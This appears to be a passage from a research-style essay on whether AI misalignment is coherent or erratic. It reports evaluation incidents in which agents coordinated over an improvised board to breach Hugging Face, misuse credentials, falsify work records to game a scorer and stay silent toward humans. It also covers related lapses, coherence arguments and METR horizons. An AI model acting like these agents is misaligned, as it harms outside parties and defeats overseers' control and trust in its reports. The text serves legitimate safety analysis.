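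We can't tell whose models are more prone to misbehave by comparing AISI's rate of 1 run in 12 with Anthropic's rate of 1 in about 23,500. AISI counted attempted breaches, none of which succeeded, while Anthropic's incidents were all successful breaches. AISI's rate also comes from a single evaluation with internet access, and Anthropic's covers a large and varied collection of tests.

### What the agents at OpenAI wanted

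Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

In ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular flaw to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof that its attack worked. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags without carrying out the attack. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag and fail them for cheating. They hoped Hugging Face held records showing how the scorer worked.

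Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get past a check they expected the scorer to run. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI never ran that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators used an AI model to sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts, and 66 in shared infrastructure or passwords more generally. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what drives its behaviour.

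The agents may have been looking for answers or for information about the scorer, but the difference matters little to the question of consistency, because both were ways to get a passing score.

Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks they couldn't do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to take part.

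This result is awkward for the hot mess view. Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer, but in the ExploitGym runs, hard tasks and long runs led many agents to the same wrong aim. The two findings don't contradict each other, because nobody has calculated error-incoherence for the ExploitGym runs and an exam question gives a model no chance to work with other copies of itself. Still, agents that get stuck on long tasks can fail in the same way.

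### How the aim passed from agent to agent

The agent that started the main message board had concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas. About ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent shared its notes. The second agent then began to organize the others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents they picked at random, 9 had received work that could be traced to it.

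Most of this work fell into three projects: swapping the test's target programs for easier ones, altering the records of the agents' work, and interfering with the grading. Each would have helped agents working on many different tasks. This resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale, because agents with different tasks sought the same access and information. But they all expected the same kind of scorer to judge them, which makes this weaker evidence of instrumental convergence.

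Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group find out what the scorer did. Each experiment required an agent to submit its work and report back through an automated message. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes pressured them. In one case, an agent that had promised to run an experiment tried to delay it, then apparently ran it after another agent urged it to keep its word.

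An agent that cared only about its own score would have had less reason to do this, though still some, because many of the volunteers believed they had already ruined their own chances by seeing the flag. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes this training encouraged them to improvise their own channels. So the group had a more stable aim than many of its members did.

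Once a promising way into Hugging Face appeared, more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that Wijk and colleagues counted as already active on the board took part in the attack, though some only briefly. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the 700 attackers were 3.5 percent of them. Error-incoherence, which for a yes-or-no act is 1 minus the rate of that act, would be about 0.97 for all the agents and less than 0.1 for the 533 already active on the board.

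The behaviour looks like a rare accident from the first figure and like a nearly automatic response to a situation from the second. The agents on the board weren't a random sample, since most got there while looking for a way to cheat. But the comparison shows that behaviour with a low overall rate can still be very consistent under the right conditions.

Communication among the agents also spread the failure, as one agent's success led to hundreds of similar acts. Nearly all the agents were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, but they joined in large numbers only after one had made a discovery and others had confirmed it.

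Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that the analysis ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process shut them down. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Even so, OpenAI reports that on July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. In the toy model of a ten-step plan, an erratic agent became much more dangerous when the next copy could resume where it had left off, as these later agents roughly did.

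### Muddle, scruples and silence

The agents were also disorganized. When they tried to work out why their computers sometimes restarted, they announced patterns that other agents soon disproved. One agent proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent and set off a response that nobody wanted. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them and only broadly hoped to find something useful.

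Their scruples were inconsistent too. They often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. A third decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

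In one odd case, an agent found a way to send email from someone else's account and asked the group whether it should write to the owner of a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent complied. The agent that vetoed it had the same handle as the one that had found the way into Hugging Face. If the handle belonged to one agent throughout, as handles on the board usually did, then an agent that had helped break into Hugging Face objected to sending this email.

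Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and didn't look for one.

The agents made little effort to hide from people. They were very interested in falsifying the record of their work, and at least 96 transcripts contain small, successful tests of ways to do so. But in the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they discussed this openly in their reasoning. This is some evidence against scheming, although the investigators say they can't rule out more subtle deception. GPT-5.6 Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the incident, did much of the investigators' analysis.

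### The lapses at AISI and Anthropic

AISI's overall rate of 8 percent is an average across models that behaved very differently. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 was therefore responsible for eight or nine of the ten runs in which a model overstepped, and five of the seven models never did. If AISI divided the 122 runs equally, each model had about 17, and Mythos 5 overstepped in about half of its runs. The equal split is an assumption, but Mythos 5 would be far above the average under any plausible split. Mythos 5 thus showed a strong tendency to overstep in this one setting, whereas Agent T lapsed only occasionally.

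Schneier calls this "genie behavior", apparently after a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't intend. The agents were trying to solve the challenge they had been given, and some of them took it too far. Nothing that AISI has reported suggests that they had any further purpose or coordinated across runs. The agents in all ten runs could therefore have had similar aims without working together, because they had the same assignment.

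Anthropic's incidents fit the accident picture best. They were rare, and they happened because someone had set up the tests wrongly. Anthropic had meant the targets to be fictional, so a model could attack a real company while believing that it was doing an exercise. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the three models involved behaved differently from one another after evidence emerged that the targets were real. From that point, continuing an attack could be a choice rather than a misunderstanding. With only six runs, we can't tell whether copies of the same model would also have differed.

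### Accident or wrong goal?

OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as an outlier that required an unlikely combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, giving models the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in production could reduce their tendency to compromise systems in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This evidence and the low rates of power-seeking in most laboratory tests make it unlikely that models do such things all the time.

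But the accident reading explains why the breach began better than it explains what followed. A factory fire may start with an unlikely combination of faults, but it doesn't pursue a goal. The agents recruited helpers, assigned them jobs, looked for another route when one was blocked, and pursued the same aim for days, even as individual runs ended.

Goal misspecification explains this part better. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit particular flaws, but the agents worked to get a pass from the scorer. They were told which flaw to use and that other methods would fail, so they didn't misunderstand the rules. OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar shortcuts.

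Hägele and colleagues recommended more research on reward hacking and goal misspecification, and the Hugging Face breach is a good example of why. But they also expected that advanced AI would be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently, and in that breach hundreds of agents did so, at least for a few days.

The agents were still very different from Agent M. Neither report gives evidence that they wanted power for use after the test. The agent that organized much of the work seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face after a search of the company's systems found no link to the test. A maximizer that weighed its options well would also have questioned sooner whether the scorer worked as it feared. The breach falls between the pictures of an incoherent system and a coherent maximizer, because the agents persistently pursued a common aim but were clumsy and only loosely committed to it.

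That was enough to do serious damage. OpenAI says that in less than 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. So a group of agents can carry out a plan with many steps without a permanent goal, as long as its members can share what they learn.

### Who saw it coming?

Sohl-Dickstein expected incoherent misalignment to be obvious at every stage of development, which would give people time to correct it. OpenAI saw warning signs before the Hugging Face breach but didn't prevent it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of the signs.

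According to OpenAI's timeline, a team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using such a board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. They took the system offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Testing resumed on July 7, and by the next evening agents had set up a new message board.

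The engineers had fixed the weaknesses but not the agents' tendency to look for them. The people leading the response also didn't realize at the time how significant the messages between agents were.

AISI did much better, though its problem was smaller and involved far fewer agents. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, and AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovery.

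### What the reported cases leave out

The known cases are a biased sample. All three come from hacking tests, in which developers ask a model to attack something and often turn off its safeguards. We can infer little from them about how often agents exceed their limits in office work, where a lapse would look less dramatic and fewer people would be checking.

The known cases also overrepresent agents that are easy to detect. Anthropic looked for breaches only after OpenAI had disclosed its own. According to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026), the intrusions went back to April, and two of the three organizations hadn't noticed them, so Anthropic might have learned of only one case if it had waited for complaints. AISI's agents were noticed because they moved unusual amounts of data, and OpenAI's because they overloaded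 a system and set off alarms. An agent that quietly took a password and never used it would have been much harder to find, and so would a competent schemer.

The bias can also make agents look worse than they are. Agents that were given an impossible task, reported it and stopped don't make the news. OpenAI compiled the investigators' main set of transcripts by searching for agents that had used the message board, so the set can't show how many other agents behaved well. OpenAI says only that its models rarely gave up on a task.

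The published accounts have also changed. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several updates by OpenAI, which reported that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and clarified that the incident at AISI was separate. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information from the independent report, though the investigators say no redaction was important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

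That investigation didn't cover whether the breach was part of a broader pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to look into such questions, with deep access for independent researchers, which could take weeks or months. In a personal essay republished from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one we get. What the agents did is well documented, but nobody has tested how much further they would have gone for a passing score.

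## Does rationality require capable AI to become coherent?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from coherent maximizers. An old argument implies that more capable systems won't stay like that, because inconsistency makes a system worse at achieving its goals, and a rational system would get rid of it. The argument works for some kinds of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that capable AI must become a coherent maximizer.

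### Paying to go round in a circle

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off even though it approves of every one. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 to swap any of them for one it prefers. It starts with A and 100 in cash. It pays 1 each time to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, which leaves it with A and 97 in cash. After ten such cycles it has A and 70.

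Sensible people can end up with cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 choosing between a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic would give up a more prestigious post for an extra $1,000 but not for an extra $500, and so prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can move the academic through all three posts and back to the first, collecting $60.

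An agent that knows all the offers in advance can escape this version by reasoning backwards from the last trade. If it held B, it would pay to get A back, so swapping C for B would leave it with A, which it likes less than C. It therefore stops after the first swap and keeps C.

Gustafsson answers by changing the offers. The trader first offers to leave the agent alone with A if it pays 1. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer B in exchange for A, and if it refuses that too, C in exchange for A. The agent knows it would accept C at the end, because it prefers C to A. It would therefore accept B before that, because it prefers B to C. So refusing to pay now means ending up with B, and the agent prefers A to B even with 1 less in cash. It pays, although it could have kept both A and its money by refusing all three offers. Foresight doesn't prevent this loss, because the agent pays to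 avoid a trade it foresees itself making.

### What the theorem says

The expected-utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern concerns an agent's preferences between lotteries. It sets four conditions:

- **Completeness:** for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
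- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to a chance p of Y, as long as the remaining chance leads to the same thing in both cases.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when

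Σ p_X(o) u(o) ≥ Σ p_Y(o) u(o),

where p_X(o) is the probability that lottery X produces outcome o. In other words, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility.

Humans often break these conditions. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a lottery with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. If nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice means 0.11 u($1m) is greater than 0.10 u($5m), and the second means the reverse. No utility function fits both choices, so these people violate independence.

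To conclude that a capable AI will meet the theorem's conditions, the argument adds two claims: that others can exploit any agent that breaks a condition, and that a capable AI won't be exploitable. Gustafsson defends money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but finds only something close to one for continuity. Suppose an agent thinks no amount of money justifies any risk of a death. It will pay $1 to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and $1 to remove a risk a thousand times smaller. This may be a poor use of money, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the agent gets something it wants each time. So an AI that treats a rule as absolute could break continuity without anyone being able to exploit it with a money pump.

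### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues that the theorem alone doesn't imply that an AI is dangerous, even if the AI meets all its conditions. Grace (2021) reconstructs his argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* to answer it. The argument relies on the fact that any behaviour, even that of Agent T or the robot that only twitches on the floor, fits some utility function. Most behaviour poses no threat to humanity, so we can't infer that a system is a threat just because it maximizes some utility function.

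The same argument applies to the money pump. If the agent values having C at noon and B at one o'clock, it got what it paid for. Grace gives the example of a traveller who pays an airline to go to Paris and then pays it again to come home. The airline hasn't exploited the traveller if they wanted a few days in Paris. We can call a series of trades a loss only if we already know something about the agent's preferences.

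In the comments on Grace's essay, Shah explains that his claim is narrower than many readers assumed. He thinks the coherence argument works if an agent cares about fairly simple things, and denies only that a system must care about things because it is superintelligent. He doubts, for example, that "caring" accurately describes GPT-3. He also thinks there are plausible reasons unrelated to coherence to expect goal-directed AI, so his argument removes only one reason for worry.

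### Agents that can't compare two things

*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the argument fails at completeness, even though completeness looks trivial because an agent that has to choose between two things will end up with one of them. Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album and prefers neither. If they were exactly indifferent, as they would be between two equal piles of cash, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they may still have no preference after the dollar is added, which the post calls a preferential gap. No utility function can represent this gap, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg plus a dollar would have a higher utility than the album.

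Such a person seems easy to exploit. Say they have the egg and $10. They might swap both for the album, since they don't prefer either side of the trade. For the same reason, they might then swap the album for the egg and $9, leaving them $1 poorer.

They can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Since they have already given up the egg and $10, they refuse the egg and $9 and keep the album. This rule could force them to act against their preferences only if everything still available were worse than something they had turned down, and a person who knew the offers in advance and planned ahead wouldn't have got into that position. This assumes that their preferences are transitive wherever they have them.

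Shah objected to the post's title and proved a small theorem that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cyclic preferences. The post's author accepted the theorem but replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximizing expected utility. Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so the gap in the argument is larger than one missing condition.

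Philosophers disagree about whether the rule is a legitimate escape. Gustafsson holds that options an agent can no longer reach shouldn't affect which of the remaining ones it is rational to choose. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, regards agents with incomplete preferences as vulnerable to money pumps. Doody also argues that, on any plausible theory of how these agents should choose, they can't both keep their preferences transitive and follow the principle that you shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse.

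These objections concern whether the agent is rational. For predicting AI, it matters more whether a system could follow the rule, and it could if it remembered what it had turned down. A better reply is that such an agent gradually comes to act like a maximizer. Once it has given up the egg and $10 for the album, it behaves as if the album were worth at least as much. But the utility function it comes to resemble depends on the order of the offers, so we could still predict little from the theorem.

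Preferential gaps could affect whether an agent seeks power. Suppose a version of Agent M had a preferential gap between staying on and being switched off, so that closing a few more repair requests wouldn't make it prefer either option. It would have no reason to give up anything to prevent a shutdown. But its preferences wouldn't rule out preventing one, so its makers would still need to give it a reason to leave the switch alone.

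### Is consistency worth the cost?

An agent might be exploitable and have no good reason to change, a possibility the philosopher Adam Bales examines in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025). According to Harris, the paper rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict what such a maximizer will do.

Bales points out that successful organizations can have cyclic preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three plans in the order Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. By two votes to one, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies compete fiercely, so if cyclic preferences did much damage, we might expect them to have abandoned majority voting. Presumably the damage is small or the benefits of voting outweigh it.

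Cyclic preferences cost an agent money only if someone knows about them, wants to exploit them and controls the things the agent wants. Suppose someone exploits a cycle once in every 10,000 decisions, and the agent loses $3 each time. Removing the cycle saves $0.0003 per decision on average, so if the extra checking costs $0.001 per decision, the agent does better by staying inconsistent. Consistent preferences also don't protect an agent from fraud, threats or a trader with better information, so an AI that wanted to keep its money might gain more from studying the stock market than from making its preferences consistent.

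An AI with inconsistent preferences may even judge that becoming consistent would make things worse. Bales imagines an AI that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is deciding how to train its successor. To make the successor's preferences consistent, it has to reverse or leave out one of these three. If the successor prefers A to C, it will sometimes pay to replace C with A. The original AI prefers C to A, so it sees this as paying for something worse.

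The benefit of consistency depends partly on which other agents an AI deals with. *Agency and Coherence* argues that an agent dealing with inanimate things falls into such traps only by chance, whereas coherent agents will look for incoherent ones to exploit. Even when exploiters are around, Bales expects an AI to be pushed only towards behaving approximately like a maximizer, and mostly in situations that it often meets or where exploitation is a serious risk.

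One of the original claims, in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, covers only violations of coherence that humans can easily foresee. Strong optimization should remove those, so the agent would look coherent to us. It might still contradict itself in ways that are too hard for people to find, but those contradictions wouldn't help people control it.

### A pressure towards goals

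Grace thinks coherence arguments can matter without proving anything, because they may make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She thinks they describe incentives that push systems towards consistency. The push can come from the system itself, its makers or competition, and she concentrates on the first.

She replies to Shah that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually wants, not on whether an observer can invent a utility function for it. She imagines two parked cars with a couple in each. The first couple is happy sitting there. In the second car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. An observer would see both cars doing the same thing, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument eventually and drive off.

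She gives a similar example in which an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to $7 for added morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 deal. Strange preferences could make these choices sensible, but if the program just wants the user to have a good membership and more money, it has a reason to change how it decides.

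Grace expects a system that repairs its own incoherence to end up wanting roughly what it wanted before. If it values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones, it could settle on 12, but it is unlikely to develop an unrelated desire. Because it wastes less, it will pursue its original aims more effectively, so she thinks growing coherence usually makes a system more goal-directed and at least slightly more dangerous.

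In the comments, she distinguishes a system that weakly has goals, which "has some sort of drive toward something, at least sometimes", from one that strongly has goals, which "pursues outcomes consistently and effectively". She argues that a system that weakly has goals has reason to become one that strongly has them. Shah agrees that this argument makes sense, but he thinks the earlier step, from being intelligent to weakly having goals, is the weaker part of the case. Neither knows how strong the pressure is.

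The pressure toward coherence may be very weak. As Grace notes, humans still fall for the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years, although designed machines have often achieved quickly what evolution did slowly. According to AI Impacts, a system would reform itself only if it noticed the inconsistency, faced a large enough risk of loss to make fixing it a priority, could change its own preferences, and saw the loss as a reason to change. An agent that approved of every trade could instead conclude that losing the money was fine.

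The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a more basic objection. He compares expected utility to the "health points" that video game characters lose when injured. Health points are related to real health, and we could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who designed an artificial liver to maximize them would go badly wrong. Similarly, he argues, nobody knows what it means for a real agent to be an expected utility maximizer, because nobody can yet say what its preferences are apart from its behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that a system of health points would still help a great deal in deciding which patients to treat first. Ngo's objection is strong against the prediction that AI will become an expected utility maximizer, but much weaker against the prediction that an assistant will stop wasting its user's money.

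### Habits that settle their own quarrels

Some alignment researchers doubt that this process would ever produce a maximizer. They think training leaves a system with many habits, each triggered in certain contexts and strengthened when it leads to reward. People and animals seem to work this way. Fear, play and friendship probably spread because they helped our ancestors have surviving children, but people value play and friendship for their own sake and don't judge everything by how many descendants it will bring them.

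Habits like these easily produce cycles. Suppose you can have five lovely plates, the same five plus ten ugly ones, or five decent ones. You might choose the mixed set over the lovely plates because spare plates are useful. You might then choose the decent plates over the mixed set because their average quality is higher, and the lovely plates over the decent ones for the same reason, which completes the cycle. But if someone charged you 25 cents for each swap, you would soon notice that you had the plates you started with and less money, and you would stop trading.

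An agent could repair conflicts as it runs into them without ranking everything it cares about on one scale. On the habits view, it goes on like this indefinitely. It doesn't want to become a global maximizer, because most of what it now cares about would lose out. Similarly, a person who was offered a pill that would make them maximize one simple quantity would have good reason to refuse it.

The pill example is convincing about single-goal behaviour but less relevant to consistent preferences, because a person can have consistent preferences about friendship, play and many other things. Someone could refuse the pill and still be glad to make their preferences consistent.

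The standard answer is that a capable AI, unlike people, could inspect its own workings, see its competing habits as a mess, and rewrite them to get more of what it wants. Defenders of the habits view reply that this assumes, without argument, that the system would see its habits as a mess.

Whether a capable AI would become coherent depends on whether it cares about the context in which it makes its choices. Suppose a system pays 15 blue balls for a red one in some situations and sells red balls for 10 blue ones in others. If it just wants balls, it loses 5 blue balls every time it buys and then sells, so it has good reason to settle on one price. But if it values red balls more on Tuesdays, as in one of Grace's examples, its choices are consistent and it has no reason to change them. Its owner might still object to its paying 15 on a Tuesday, and would then have a reason to change the system.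 Trhlik and colleagues couldn't tell whether a new setting changed models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user wanted, so we don't know which case describes current models.

A system might also build a separate maximizer to do some job without changing its own habits. That would be dangerous even if the builder never became coherent, but it requires someone to know how to build a maximizer.

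### A tendency with no goal behind it

Coherence arguments have little bearing on Agent T, which occasionally takes the administrator's password for no further purpose. A lapse that varies from run to run isn't a cycle of preferences, and a theorem about preferences can't cause T to care about having access if it doesn't already.

Suppose instead that T weakly has goals. It values finishing a job at 10, and its dislike of exceeding its permissions varies from 8 to 12 depending on trivial details of the situation. When a job can't be finished without the password, T takes the password if its dislike is below 10 and leaves it if its dislike is above 10. If T noticed this and wanted to be consistent, it would settle on one figure. If it settled on 9, it would take the password every time a job depended on it, and if it settled on 11, it never would.

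Both versions of T are coherent. The one that settles on 9 now seeks power consistently rather than occasionally, though it has no use for the password after the job unless its goals extend beyond the job. The one that settles on 11 no longer seeks power. Consistency gives T a reason to settle on one figure, but no reason to choose 9 over 11.

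## Does training turn scattered tendencies into consistent ones?

An agent like T has no reason of its own to start taking the administrator's password every time. Its developers may make its behavior consistent without meaning to, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Training makes models more persistent at the tasks people give them. Whether it also makes power-seeking more consistent depends largely on whether seeking power raises the score during training, and experiments have produced changes in both directions.

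### Why developers want persistence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and its developers adjust it to make the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. On long tasks, attempts in which the model loses track of the work score badly, so training reinforces whatever keeps it on task. Buyers also want models that stay on task, since an agent that forgets its instructions after an hour is no use for a job that takes a day.

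Some people who worry about AI takeover also argue that an AI too erratic to take over the world would be too erratic to win customers, so the systems companies end up selling will be steady enough to do both. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* adds that the source of the steadiness hardly matters. It could come from larger models, further training or the software around a model, but "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to pursue long, complex goals together to do anything useful. Another commenter concedes that one could build a system that handles familiar problems brilliantly but can't break a new problem into familiar ones. Such a system would go astray on long jobs, but AI companies aren't trying to build it.

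This is convincing about long-task persistence, but it doesn't show that a system will pursue a single goal. A comment on the same post points out that people get better at whatever they take on without their projects forming one larger project.

Persistence at assigned tasks is also different from persistence in seeking power. An agent that works on a software bug for a whole day and then gives up its passwords is as persistent at its task as one that keeps them. However, buyers may do little to favour the agent that gives them up, because they can see whether the bug is fixed but will seldom notice an unused password in the agent's notes.

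### How persistent are current models?

METR's "time horizons" are the best-known measure. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the time people took. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate.

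Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took these figures from METR's data file in October 2026. The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

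From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of about 2.4, but the 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of only about 1.4. The intervals are too wide to show that reliability is falling behind, and METR says the two horizons have followed very similar long-run trends.

The growth has surprised people who follow it closely. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she already thought her prediction much too conservative, though she didn't take the 12 hours literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The set includes few very long tasks, and METR has often had to guess how long they take people. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns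 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

Outside analysts have checked METR's method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since every one could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts by as much as individuals usually differ. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

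Horizons also overstate what models can do in ordinary work, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons, and that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Still, persistence is growing in real work too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that need four to eight.

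METR's November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models had to design new tests of AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. This fits how developers train models. Epoch AI found that recent progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply.

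These figures measure task difficulty, not power-seeking. They don't show how long an agent stays on course either, since agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people. But METR's tasks require some persistence. A typical long one is debugging a complicated program in which each fix reveals a new problem, and METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

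### Longer horizons with less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found that errors become less consistent on longer tasks. This is compatible with rapidly growing horizons, because a horizon depends on how often a model fails, while error-incoherence depends on whether it fails at the same things each time.

Suppose every task is a chain of steps, and at each step the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a random slip that ruins the task. It will succeed half the time on tasks of about 693 steps. If training cuts the chance of a slip to 1 in 4,000, that length rises to about 2,770 steps, so the model is four times as persistent. On tasks of 700 steps, its success rate rises from 50 to 84 percent. With pass-or-fail scoring, error-incoherence is the chance that another run at the same task would succeed after a failed run, so it also rises from 0.5 to 0.84, which means the model's remaining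 errors are less consistent even though it is more persistent.

Real failures are less random than that. According to METR, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two-thirds of its failures came from tasks it always failed. Another attempt would then have fixed only about one failure in six, an error-incoherence of 0.17. No other success rate on the mixed tasks would raise this noticeably.

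METR makes only six attempts at each task, so GPT-5 may have had a small chance of succeeding at some tasks it seemed always to fail. The true figure is therefore probably somewhat higher, but still likely well below the 0.5 that purely random slips would produce at that success rate. A model that fails a task every time may simply lack a skill, so this isn't evidence of a bad goal.

The example also shows a limit to the trend that Hägele and colleagues found. On any pass-or-fail measure, error-incoherence can't be higher than the success rate. A model fails every time on tasks far beyond its ability, so the rise in incoherence with length must eventually reverse. Errors may be least consistent on tasks that a model has nearly mastered, which are also the tasks people are most likely to delegate to it.

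### What training does to a 2 percent habit

A simplified model of reinforcement learning illustrates how training can affect a power-seeking tendency. T takes the administrator's password in 2 percent of its runs, so the odds are 1 to 49. Suppose each round of training multiplies those odds by 1.5 if runs where T takes the password score better than runs where it doesn't, and divides them by 1.5 if they score worse.

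| Rounds of training | Password raises the score | Password makes no difference | Password lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 13% | 2% | 0.27% |
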